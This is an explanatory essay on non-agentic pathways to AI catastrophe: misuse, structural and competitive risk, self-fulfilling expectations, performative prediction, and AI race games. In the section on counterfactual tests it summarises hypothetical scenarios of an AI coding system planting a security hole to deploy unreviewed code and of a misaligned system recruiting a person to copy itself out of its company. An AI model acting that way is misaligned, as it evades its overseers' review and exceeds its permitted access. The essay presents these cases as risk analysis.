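# How AI Could Cause Harm Without Harmful Machine Goals: Collective Expectations, Misuse and Structural Risk

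## Whose aim explains the harm: a machine's, a person's or nobody's

Artificial intelligence (AI) can contribute to large-scale harm by pursuing a harmful goal of its own, but it can also do so through non-agentic pathways, which do not require such a goal. People can use AI to attack other people. Companies and states can compete so hard that each accepts dangers it would rather avoid. People's beliefs about AI can change their behaviour enough to make those beliefs come true. A group can also make a worse judgement than it could have made with the information its members have.

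Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that AI could cause even the worst outcomes without being conscious or hostile. They consider harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment alongside misaligned autonomous systems, and add that these mechanisms need not share causes or safeguards. Distinguishing them therefore helps in choosing safeguards. Better server security at an AI company, for example, may stop a thief, but it does little to reduce competition between two states that are each afraid of falling behind.

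### Basic terms

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on data. A language model, for instance, takes in a question and produces an answer. An AI system is the model together with its interface, filters and other software. An AI agent is a system that can also act by working through a task in many steps, running programs and sending messages. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) treat this ability to act as the one important difference between agents and earlier generative models, because an agent directly affects its surroundings and the systems it connects to.

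Here, a machine has a goal if its behaviour keeps steering toward some outcome as circumstances change, whether or not it has feelings or desires. The goal is the machine's own when neither its developers nor its users intended it. Misalignment is a broader term for any mismatch between what a system tends to do and what those people intend. Under these definitions, an AI agent that faithfully carries out a criminal's instructions is, awkwardly, part of a non-agentic pathway, because the harmful goal is the criminal's.

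A threat model describes who or what causes a harm, by which steps and under which conditions. The practice comes from computer security. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes how it works for deliberate attacks. The analyst identifies possible attackers and their motives, considers what the AI system would add to their capabilities, and sets out the most plausible paths to harm and the damage expected from each. When there is no attacker, the analyst has to identify incentives instead of motives.

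Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of whole societies or of humanity. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish severe but recoverable disasters from three permanent outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent loss of human influence over the future. Evidence that AI could cause a recoverable disaster is not yet evidence that it could cause any of these outcomes, since each further step needs its own argument.

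### Accidents, misuse and structure

By 2019 it was standard to divide the risks from AI into accidents and misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an essay for the legal and security site Lawfare, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) explain this division and argue that it leaves out a great deal. Misuse means that people use AI unethically. The clearest cases are malicious, such as faking a video to disrupt an election. An accident means that the system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. Loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems whose actions matter to them, is traditionally classed as an accident.

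Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that the categories of misuse and accident direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who abused the technology or the system that failed. The proposed remedies then mostly address that step, through ethical guidelines for engineers, limits on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. But a technology can do damage even when it works as designed and nobody abuses it. Their historical example is the European railway network before the First World War. Its interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, and on one prominent interpretation this helped to turn a crisis among largely defensive powers into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.

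Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore add a structural perspective, which covers how structure and AI affect each other. "Structure" is social scientists' term for the environment and incentives within which people act.

AI can change the structure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to hit back after a nuclear attack, so that nobody gains by striking first. States protect this second-strike capability by hiding missiles and submarines. Suppose that AI makes surveillance data much easier to collect and process, so that a rival can track those forces and perhaps destroy them. In a crisis, a government that fears losing its deterrent is under pressure to escalate while it still can, even if its motives are purely defensive. AI would then have raised the risk of nuclear war, although no system had malfunctioned and no one had set out to misuse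 AI. The war itself need not involve any autonomous weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible the scenario is. Because the pressure comes from fear, a mistaken belief about what AI can find might be enough to produce it.

Causation runs the same way in less dramatic settings. If AI helps attackers of computer networks more than defenders, states have more reason to break into each other's networks early. If it favors large firms, markets may drift toward monopoly, and if it makes personal data more profitable, privacy may erode.

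Structure also changes how people build and use AI. When one of Uber's self-driving cars was in a fatal crash in early 2018, commentators at first blamed a brittle vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project. Career and market incentives therefore contributed to what had looked like a purely technical accident. Such pressures are harder to control between states because no higher authority can impose rules on them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the American defence policymaker Bob Work, who expected the United States to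 adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from operating at machine speed.

Many later schemes also include harms of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, with loss of control under malfunctions and labour-market effects under systemic risks. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) start with responsibility. The first question in their decision tree is whether any unified group is primarily accountable for the technology. If there is one, the next questions are about what that group expected and intended. If there is none, they call the Problem diffusion of responsibility. Their real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion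 dollars off the US stock market within minutes, though people were able to reverse the damage afterwards.

### Two counterfactual tests

To help settle whose aim, if anyone's, explains a harm, we can ask whether the harm would remain if the AI system had no goal of its own (the goal test) and whether it would remain if every person involved meant well (the goodwill test).

Shah and colleagues describe a loss-of-control scenario in which developers train a system to write code and reward it according to how many of its changes they accept and deploy. The developers want good code, but the system learns to pursue deployment itself. Once they trust it, they give it more permissions and less supervision, and it slips in a change containing a security hole through which it can later deploy code that nobody reviews. Without its goal, the system would have no reason to plant the hole, so the harm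 fails the goal test. It passes the goodwill test because the developers meant well throughout.

Misuse shows the opposite pattern. A hacker asks an AI system for help attacking critical infrastructure, and the system helps. The system needs no goal of its own to do this, so the attack could still happen without one, but it would not happen if the hacker meant well.

Nobody's aim explains the war in the deterrence case. The harm remains after both changes, because the surveillance software has no goal to remove and the governments on both sides may want only safety.

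Misuse is therefore non-agentic only on the machine's side, since a person has the harmful aim. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that the system in such a case may function exactly as its designers planned. Making a system perfectly obedient to its user would therefore keep it from acting on harmful aims of its own, but would not safeguard against misuse. Shah and colleagues limit the term "misuse" to users who act against the developer's intent, which would leave out a government that builds an AI weapon and then uses it as planned. Critch and Russell cover that case under criminal and state weaponisation. The wider definition, harm that a person or group intends and uses AI to bring about, fits the goodwill test better.

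Two limits of the tests affect the results. One is that the tests do not separate plain mistakes from structural harms. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI agent that runs a power grid, does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, and burns it out. That harm survives both tests, as an arms race does, although the two have little in common. They can be separated by asking whether changing one actor or one system would have prevented the harm. A better-informed agent would not have burned out the line. Shah and colleagues define structural harms as those that would not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls.

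The phrase "meant well" also limits the goodwill test. Few people want a catastrophe, but many might accept some risk of one for a large enough gain. A comment under a post on the subject uses a legal scale that runs from intent, through oblique intent (a side effect the person knew about), recklessness (a known chance of harm) and negligence (a chance the person ought to have known about), down to true accident. The goodwill test works best if it removes only the intent to harm. If it also removed recklessness and negligence, it would exclude much of the behaviour that a structural account is meant to explain.

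Some cases fail both tests. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the company. The harm may depend on both the system's goal and the person's. Shah and colleagues say that their four areas (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) can overlap and don't cover every case.

### Is "structural risk" a class of risks?

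An obvious objection is that every harm has structural causes. The Uber crash was an accident, but market pressure contributed to it. Misuse has such causes too, for example when researchers publish a powerful model to improve their reputations and others use it for mass misinformation. Even loss of control, the standard case of a machine with its own aims, seems to depend on incentives. Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that it can be rational for a company to deploy a system that may be misaligned, because the company collects the benefits while the rest of society carries most of the risk. Each deployment adds only a little danger, but the dangers accumulate, and a competitor who accepts more risk gives the others a reason to do the same. One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that asked 272 specialists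 to rate AI risks, revised their scores after reading other participants' comments, on the grounds that quite severe scenarios can be traced back to bad competitive dynamics. This is one participant's view and not a finding of the panel, but if the reasoning holds generally, every harm would count as a "structural risk" and the category would not help to classify them.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum written in collaboration with Jess Whittlestone, largely accepts the premise. It treats structure mainly as a perspective that one can take on any risk. The post builds on an analogy from Zwetsloot and Dafoe, that to prevent avalanches it may be better to look at the steepness of the slope than to stop every hiker who might set one off. One can therefore ask how much structural causes contribute to a particular risk, and how much changing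 incentives would reduce it compared with other measures, but it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural.

The post still distinguishes two groups of cases that the perspective brings out: AI risks with structural causes, such as the Uber crash, and risks that hardly look like AI risks, such as nuclear war, to which AI contributes by changing incentives. Both groups overlap with accidents and misuse, but some cases in each involve neither malice nor incompetence. According to a footnote, one could define a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, provided one admits that its edges are vague. In the comments, the author later doubted that the labels were worth having, because things go wrong through bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, often through a mixture, and it is unclear what it means to say that a case is "mostly" one of them.

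The Alignment Forum post *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023; "x-risk" is short for existential risk) recommends the *Clarifications* as a primer. It then claims that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change, which is the sort of claim the *Clarifications* warns against. Krueger mainly objects to the old division of risks into accident and misuse. He argues that calling harm an accident excuses developers who knew or should have known the danger, and that calling it misuse suggests a villain, when the more likely culprits are somewhat selfish people who accept a little existential risk for a large personal benefit.

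Several replies dispute what the word "accident" implies. John Wentworth associates it with industrial accidents, where the risk was often painfully obvious and nobody dealt with it. Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper, points out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. "Structural" sounds to him as if no particular person or organisation had done wrong. Krueger grants that this is a good point about rhetoric, but still thinks that talk of accidents leads people to conclude that developers need only be more careful, and to overlook the incentives that discourage care.

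Steven Byrnes defends part of the old distinction on other grounds. An AI system might kill everyone even though the people who switched it on did not want that, or because they did. In his experience, newcomers keep assuming the second when he means the first, so he wants words that distinguish them. But he agrees that some cases are neither accident nor misuse. In his example, two countries at war each use advanced AI, each system does what its generals want, and the crossfire wipes out humanity. The goodwill test gives a clear answer here only if one first specifies the harm. The generals intended enemy deaths, but none of them intended extinction, and the conflict between them explains that harm.

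Much of the disagreement goes away if we separate two questions: whose aim explains the harm, and what conditions made the harm likely. We can answer the first fairly well with the tests. The second applies to every case, including those where a machine or a criminal supplies the aim, so Carlsmith's scenario can be loss of control and also have strong structural causes. The class name "structural risk" is best kept for risks that come mainly from incentives and relations among actors, so that replacing any one actor would not remove them. The boundary of that class is still vague. A more stubborn engineer at Uber might have kept the brake on, or might have lost the argument to a colleague under the same pressure. Someone who believes the first would class the crash as an accident, while someone who believes the second would class it as a structural harm.

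## Self-fulfilling expectations: what they are and when they occur

A belief can help cause a harm that no person or machine is aiming at, as a mistaken fear might in the deterrence example. The American sociologist W. I. Thomas stated the general idea, now called the Thomas theorem: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences."

Thomas's sentence covers every consequence of a belief. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) examines the narrower case in which people believe something false about their situation and make it true by acting on it. Its main example is an invented bank in 1932, which is sound until a rumour spreads that it cannot pay its depositors. They queue for their money, the queues alarm more depositors, and the bank fails within two days. Anyone who believed the rumour can then cite the failure as proof. This does not happen in astronomy,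 because predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit.

Merton applied the idea to war and to race. Two nations that think war is inevitable may each arm in response to the other until they do fight. In the United States, white trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because they regarded them as strikebreakers. This left Black workers with few openings except the jobs employers offered during strikes. Many took those jobs, and the unionists took this as confirmation of their opinion. As evidence that exclusion came first, Merton notes that Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries where the unions had begun to admit Black members.

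Here, a self-fulfilling expectation means a belief that causes behaviour which makes the belief true, where it would otherwise have been false. A self-defeating expectation causes behaviour that prevents what it predicts. Merton called the latter a "suicidal prophecy" and left it to a footnote, but it matters a good deal for AI, because the same forecast might work either way. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Save 2050*, propose a worldwide forecasting platform and worry about both effects. If people trusted a gloomy forecast, they might panic, grab resources or give up, and so help to bring the gloomy future about. They might also change course and prove the forecast wrong. Zhang and colleagues recommend conditional wording, such as what will happen if nobody acts, but they have no evidence on which response is more common. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains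 that accounts of gradual AI catastrophe include only feedback that makes matters worse, although an alarmed society may also resist. (A "social singularity" is his term for an upheaval that people's expectation of advanced AI sets off.)

### Telling a self-fulfilling belief from a correct one

People often expect something because it was already going to happen. Depositors run on insolvent banks as well as solvent ones, and afterwards the two kinds of run look much the same. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, therefore relies on a counterfactual, asking whether a different belief, with everything else unchanged, would have led to a different outcome. A teacher's belief that a pupil was gifted helped to create the pupil's results if the pupil would have done worse had the teacher thought them mediocre.

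The test excludes some well-known examples. According to Merton, white Americans believed that Black people were less intelligent, spent less on Black schools for that reason, and then cited the poor results as evidence. Biggs suspects that the belief was mostly a rationalisation of hatred and fear. If he is right, the belief did not cause the poor results, and correcting it would have changed little.

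Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved wrongly think their belief merely reflects the facts. British drivers keep left because they expect others to, but they know this, so Biggs considers it only a convention. The definition above leaves this requirement out because a depositor who knows that the bank was sound, and withdraws money only because others are doing so, does as much damage as one who believes the rumour.

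Experiments have shown that false beliefs can fulfil themselves, but not that they often do. In the studies that Biggs reviews, researchers picked pupils at random and told their teachers at the start of a school year that these pupils had unusual promise. Under the most favourable conditions, about 63% of those pupils later scored above the comparison group's median on an IQ test, compared with the 50% expected if there were no effect. In ordinary classrooms, however, teachers' expectations were usually accurate to begin with, and the effects of wrong ones seemed to fade over later years.

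Biggs suggests several conditions that make self-fulfilling expectations more likely. The believer may have power over the other party, or a reputation for expertise, so that nobody challenges the belief before it takes effect. Someone may profit from spreading the belief, as sellers of useless remedies do. Or wrongly dismissing the belief may do far more harm than wrongly acting on it. A depositor who withdraws needlessly loses very little, while one who wrongly trusts the bank may lose everything, so it is rational to act on a rumour without checking it.

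### A bank run with two equilibria

Suppose a bank owes $1 to each of 100 depositors, who can all withdraw it today but do not need it until next year. The bank has lent the money out, and its loans will be worth $120 next year but would sell for only $60 today.

If all the depositors stay, the bank collects 120, pays everyone in full and has 20 left over. A single depositor who withdrew early would still receive 1, so nobody gains by leaving. If all of them run, the bank has to sell its loans for 60, which covers only 60 of the 100 claims. Those who run receive 0.60 on average, while anyone who stayed would receive nothing, so nobody gains by staying. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, because nobody gains by changing their own action while the others keep theirs. The loans are the same in both cases, and only the depositors' expectations of each other differ.

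To pay out 1 today, the bank must sell loans that would have been worth 2 next year. After k withdrawals (up to 60), it will have 120 − 2k next year to pay the remaining 100 − k depositors. That is enough as long as k is no more than 20. After 40 withdrawals, 60 people share 40, or about 0.67 each, and after 60 withdrawals nothing is left. So a depositor who expects more than 20 others to withdraw does better by joining them, even if she is certain that the loans are good. Under the two tests from the previous section, neither a machine's goal nor a person's ill will causes this harm.

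Expectations can decide the outcome only if the bank's loans will be worth enough next year to pay everyone but could not be sold for enough today. If the loans were going to be worth only 80 next year, the bank could not pay everyone even if everyone waited, and a rumour of insolvency would be true. If the bank could sell the loans today for 100 or more, a run could not hurt the depositors who stayed, so they would have no reason to join it.

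Deposit insurance prevents bank runs by changing depositors' payoffs. Once a government guarantees every deposit, depositors have no reason to run, whatever they expect others to do. Merton reports that in the years around the crash of 1929, an average of 2,276 American banks a year suspended operations. In the twelve years after the country introduced federal deposit insurance and other banking laws, the average was 28. The other laws and the economic recovery may explain part of the fall, but the comparison supports Merton's view that changing an institution can do more than telling people their fears are groundless.

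### The objection from global games

The model with two equilibria does not explain why a run starts on one day and not another. Morris and Shin (1998), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, raise this problem about speculative attacks on fixed exchange rates. Several European currencies had been vulnerable to a successful attack for at least two years before the crises of the early 1990s, and the Mexican peso perhaps for one year. If a shift in beliefs was enough to trigger the attacks, the model does not explain why beliefs shifted when they did.

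In Morris and Shin's model, the government gives up the fixed exchange rate when the economy is very weak, even if nobody attacks. When the economy is very strong, an attack cannot earn speculators enough to cover its cost. In between, the currency is "ripe for attack". If all speculators know exactly how strong the economy is, and know that the others know, an attack and no attack are both equilibria in this range. Morris and Shin then give each speculator a slightly inaccurate private reading of the economy's strength, so that nobody can be sure what the others have seen. Each state of the economy now has only one outcome, with the currency falling whenever the economy is below a certain threshold and never above it. Economists call models of this type global games.

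*Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling* (Morris and Shin, 2001) illustrates the reasoning with a bank run. A depositor who withdraws gets a payoff of 0, and one who stays gets r − w, where r measures the return on the bank's investments and w is the share of the other depositors who withdraw. If everyone knows r exactly and it lies between 0 and 1, there are again two equilibria, because staying pays r if all the others stay but r − 1, a loss, if they all withdraw.

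Now suppose each depositor gets a private reading of r with a tiny error, and stays if the reading is above some threshold and withdraws if it is below. A depositor whose reading is exactly at the threshold must be undecided. With very small errors, she should think the others' readings are about equally likely to be higher or lower than hers, so she expects half of them to withdraw. Staying is then worth r − ½ to her, and she can be undecided only if that equals 0, so the threshold must be r = ½. Morris and Shin prove that no other equilibrium exists, provided that the private readings are accurate enough compared with what everybody knew beforehand.

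Beliefs still matter in this model. A bank with r = 0.4 would survive if everyone stayed, and it fails only because the depositors expect each other to leave. But the state of the bank determines what they can reasonably expect of each other. Fundamentals, the economists' word for underlying conditions such as the quality of the loans, therefore affect the outcome more than beliefs do. Morris and Shin warn that the correlation between weak fundamentals and bank failures cannot alone show that beliefs played no part. People are most pessimistic about each other's beliefs when fundamentals are weak, so we should find that mostly weak banks fail even if self-fulfilling beliefs are important.

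The argument's reliance on private information may be a weakness. A public announcement has an outsized effect in Morris and Shin's model because each person learns from it what everyone else has heard. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, their later paper, first circulated in 2007, notes the objection that markets constantly produce public information, above all prices, which people might use to coordinate. More than one outcome may then be possible again. A widely reported forecast about AI would also be public information, so it is hard to say in advance which version of the model suits it better.

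Evidence from American banking history mostly supports explanations based on fundamentals, although Biggs finds some on each side. In the panic of 1893, banks that suspended withdrawals and later reopened had looked no weaker beforehand than banks that came through unscathed, which suggests that runs did hit sound banks. In the 1920s, deposit insurance in some states roughly halved the suspensions that regulators blamed on runs, but these were only a small proportion of all suspensions. Biggs finds little evidence that runs often forced solvent banks to close for good. Even in the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting of Merton's parable, the banks that failed had differed from the survivors beforehand. Solvent banks could survive a panic because their large depositors, who knew more about their finances, kept their money in.

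### Creating an outcome and amplifying one

A belief can also have a large effect without being able to choose between outcomes. Let q be the share of a population that people expect to take some action, such as hoarding fuel, and suppose that the share who then do it is 0.1 + 0.8q. One person in ten would hoard in any case, and the rest do it because they expect others to. The expectation is correct only if q = 0.1 + 0.8q, which gives

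q = 0.1 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5.

Half the population hoards, five times the baseline of one in ten.

This is the only resting point, though, and the share moves toward it wherever expectations start. If people expect everyone to hoard, 90% do. Once they expect 90%, the share falls to 82%, then to about 76%, and continues toward 50%. If they start by expecting nobody to hoard, it rises through 10%, 18% and 24% toward 50%. A false alarm therefore increases hoarding only temporarily. In such a case, belief amplifies an outcome that has other causes, so addressing those causes helps. Cutting the baseline from 10% to 5% would also halve the final share, to 25%.

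The result is different if the response is S-shaped, meaning that people hardly react when they expect few others to act, react strongly in the middle range and then level off. One such rule is 0.1 + 0.8(3q² − 2q³). As before, 10% act when nobody is expected to and 90% act when everybody is. But this rule has two stable resting points, at about 15% and 85%. An expectation of exactly 50% would also confirm itself, but the smallest disturbance would move the population away from it. If people start by expecting 45%, the share falls toward 15%, and if they start by expecting 55%, it rises toward 85%. The people and their circumstances are identical in both cases, so the difference in outcome comes from the initial belief alone.

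Near a resting point, mistaken expectations gradually correct themselves if one more percentage point of expected hoarding leads to less than one more point of actual hoarding, and they grow if it leads to more than one. The increase is 0.8 points everywhere under the straight-line rule, but it reaches 1.2 in the middle of the S-shaped one. To show that a belief could create a disaster, one therefore has to know not just that people respond to expectations, but how strongly and over what range.

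A music experiment in Biggs's review looks more like amplification. Researchers put songs online, showed how many times each had been downloaded, and then reversed the ranking so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular. Downloads shifted toward the songs that were falsely ranked highly, but the very best songs gradually regained popularity.

### Predictions that change their own data

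The expectation can also come from a statistical model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In the paper's example, a bank's model predicts that an applicant is likely to default, so the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

To define the idea precisely, let θ stand for the settings of a model. D(θ) is the distribution of cases, meaning people's characteristics and outcomes, that results once somebody acts on the model's predictions. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a case Z, and E is the average over cases. A model with settings θₛ is performatively stable if

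θₛ = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z ~ D(θₛ).

After people have acted on the model, no other settings would fit the resulting cases better. If the bank retrained it on the new data, it would get the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and the data do not react too strongly to changes in the model. Without those conditions, retraining may never reach a stable model.

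A simplified version of one of their examples shows that a stable forecast is not always the most accurate one. A coin would land heads 60% of the time if the forecast had no effect, but the chance of heads rises by 0.3 percentage points for every point by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast exceeds 50% by 0.1/(1 − 0.3), or about 14.3 points, which has the same form as the hoarding sum. With that forecast of 64.3%, the coin lands heads 64.3% of the time. But a forecast of 75% has a slightly smaller average squared error, even though the coin then lands heads only 67.5% of the time, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. Rewarding a forecaster only for accuracy may therefore also reward it for pushing the world toward outcomes that are easy to forecast. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) adds that the gap between a stable model and the best one can be arbitrarily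 large.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that nobody can refute a stable model's optimality from the data that the model itself induces. This is especially worrying in medicine, where van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues warn in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) that an accurate model can still do harm.

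Suppose that, among patients with a certain scan result, 50% survive if doctors give them a demanding treatment and 20% survive if they don't. A model forecasts 20% survival for the group. The doctors conclude that the treatment would only add to these patients' suffering, so they withhold it, and 20% survive, exactly as forecast. If the model had forecast 50%, the doctors would have treated the patients and half would have survived, so that forecast would have been just as accurate. Both models are stable, as both outcomes were for the bank, but the first leads to three more deaths for every ten patients. An auditor who only compares forecasts with outcomes cannot tell whether the hospital has the more harmful model. To find out, the hospital would have to learn what happens under a different treatment decision, for instance through a randomised trial.

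Treatment can also make a good prediction look bad. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that doctors sometimes predict an illness so that they can prevent it. If a warning leads to treatment and the patient stays well, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. A model retrained on such records, without data on who was treated, might learn that these patients were never in danger. Language models that learn from text about AI may form a similar loop through a different mechanism.

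### Belief in an AI's predictions: the Newcomb experiments

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested whether people change their behaviour merely because they think an AI has predicted it. Its four online studies, with 1,305 participants in total, used a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choice and prediction.

A participant sees two boxes. Box A always holds $1. Box B holds $3 if the AI predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted that they would take both. The participant doesn't know the prediction but knows that the contents of Box B can no longer change. Whatever Box B holds, taking both boxes ("two-boxing") earns $1 more than taking only Box B ("one-boxing"). One-boxing makes sense mainly for people who treat their own choice as a sign of what the AI predicted.

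The AI was fictional, and Naito and Shirado told participants nothing about its accuracy. In the comparison groups of the first two studies, a random device such as a picker wheel decided what went into Box B.

| Study | Participants | One-boxing without a prediction | With an AI prediction | With a human expert's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 26.0% | 41.0% | – |
| 2, no interaction beforehand | 601 (both versions) | 15.3% | 45.0% | – |
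| 2, interaction beforehand | | 15.3% | 42.0% | – |
| 3, hypothetical stories | 303 | 10.6% | 26.7% | 36.6% |

In the interactive version of Study 2, some participants first chatted with a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which asked about their decisions and ended by claiming to know what they would do next. The chat made no detectable difference. Pooling Studies 1 and 2, Naito and Shirado found that the AI framing multiplied the odds of one-boxing by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). Odds are the number of people who one-box divided by the number who do not, so this does not mean that 3.39 times as many people one-boxed.

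Naito and Shirado conclude that over 40% of participants treated the AI as an authority on their own behaviour. That figure is probably too high, because between 15% and 26% gave up the sure dollar even when a random device filled the box. The difference between the groups, 15 percentage points in Study 1 and about 28 in Study 2, is a better measure. The same caution applies to the reported 10.7% to 42.9% loss in earnings, because it compares participants with people who all take both boxes.

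Study 3 replaced the boxes with three everyday stories. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer you a job, based on a prediction of whether you would go to interviews elsewhere, and you must decide whether to accept another firm's invitation to interview. Declining corresponds to one-boxing. Predictions by human experts had a stronger effect here than predictions by AI (odds ratio 1.67). Whatever causes the effect is evidently not specific to machines, and Naito and Shirado compare it to the older authority of oracles and diviners. Participants' answers in this study did not affect how much they were paid.

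It is less clear why people gave up the dollar. With these payoffs, someone who treats their choice as evidence of what the AI predicted should one-box only if they think the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. In Study 2, participants in the AI groups estimated its accuracy at about 62% on average, above chance but below that threshold. One-boxers and two-boxers also gave similar estimates, so trust in the AI cannot be the whole explanation. Naito and Shirado propose that one-boxers tie their final choice more closely to the choice they expect to make. But some participants' explanations suggest confusion. Several one-boxers said they had tried to do the opposite of what the AI expected, which earns nothing because an AI that expects someone to take both boxes leaves Box B empty.

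### What the rise in accuracy means

Study 4 comes closest to a self-fulfilling prophecy. Its 201 participants played five rounds and saw the result after each. The AI always predicted one-boxing for about half of them and two-boxing for the rest. Although these predictions never changed, the share that were correct rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, so someone who saw only the AI's accuracy might have concluded that it was learning.

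Nearly all of the rise came from the group for whom the AI always predicted two-boxing. In that group Box B was always empty, so anyone who chose it alone got nothing that round. Many of them switched to taking both boxes, which made the prediction correct. When the AI always predicted one-boxing, the share of one-boxers hardly changed.

Since Naito and Shirado assigned the two kinds of prediction at random, the study shows that a fixed, arbitrary prediction can change behaviour and so become more accurate. It does not show that faith in AI was the reason, because a participant who finds a box empty round after round has a good financial reason to take the dollar as well, whoever filled the box. Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy also stayed flat, at about 58%, which does not look like growing faith. Separating the effect of faith in AI from the effect of the empty boxes would require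 a group who found the same boxes empty but were told nothing about predictions, and Study 4 had no such group. Naito and Shirado argue that a random device would not have been a suitable control, because it cannot convey a steady expectation about what someone will do.

One result suggests that money wasn't the only influence on participants' choices. In the last round, 30.6% of the group with the empty boxes still took only Box B, twice the share in the random groups of Study 2. But the comparison is rough, because the random groups had played only once and were in a different study.

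For the question of catastrophe, the most serious limitation is that every participant decided alone. Nobody's payoff depended on what another participant did, so one person's fear could not give another person a reason to be afraid. Bank runs and the S-shaped response both depend on that happening. Naito and Shirado acknowledge that they left out strategic interaction, social norms and history to isolate a basic mechanism. Their studies show that some people's choices respond to a supposed prediction, but they do not measure how steeply a group responds to what it expects of its own members.

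The stakes were also tiny. Participants could earn a bonus of at most $4, and the sure gain they could give up was $1. People may think harder when the stakes are higher, or they may become more frightened, and the experiments don't show which. The AI also didn't predict anything, so we can't infer from the results how people would treat a system with a proven record. Naito and Shirado expect that such a system might have stronger effects, but they have not tested this.

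Finally, the predictions concerned a participant's own next move. A catastrophe would more likely involve governments or companies that act on beliefs about each other over months or years. They have advisers, rivals and time to check the facts, and sometimes institutions that protect them if others act first, as deposit insurance protects savers in a bank run. To argue that they could cause a disaster by expecting it, as in a race to build advanced AI, one would need to estimate how much more likely each is to take a dangerous step when it expects the others to do so.

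## Expectations about an AI race and an AI economy

How strongly a government or company reacts to what it expects of a rival depends on what each could gain or lose. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. The case rests on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, a country's security therefore depends on who gets it first, and some other country is racing or soon will be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant much of this for the sake of argument but think the last assumption could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

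For belief in a race to make the race, four things have to be true:

1. A government or company believes that its rival is racing or is about to.
2. Because of that belief, it moves faster or takes less care than it otherwise would.
3. The rival notices and speeds up in turn.
4. The rival would not have raced anyway.

If only the fourth is false, the belief was simply correct. For the third, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest two mechanisms. Racing may convince a rival that it must race too or be dominated, and may also convince it, wrongly, that mutual restraint was never possible.

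### A game in which expectations decide

Suppose two countries each choose between developing AI carefully and racing. The table gives one country's payoffs, and the other country's are the mirror image.

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 | 0 |
| Racing | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the chance that the rival is careful. Being careful then yields 4p on average, and racing yields 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Being careful is the better choice only if 4p is greater than 2 + p, so p must exceed 2/3.

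It is therefore an equilibrium for both countries to be careful, and also for both to race. A country that is sure its rival will be careful has no reason to race, since it gets 4 by being careful and 3 by racing. But a country that sees a 60% chance that its rival will be careful will race, and so will one that has no idea and puts the chance at 50%. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone.

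If the 3 becomes 5, overtaking a careful rival is worth more than mutual care. Racing is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p for every possible p. Each country does better by racing, whatever it expects the other to do, although both would prefer 4 each to 2 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance cannot help, and only a change in the payoffs can, such as a treaty with penalties.

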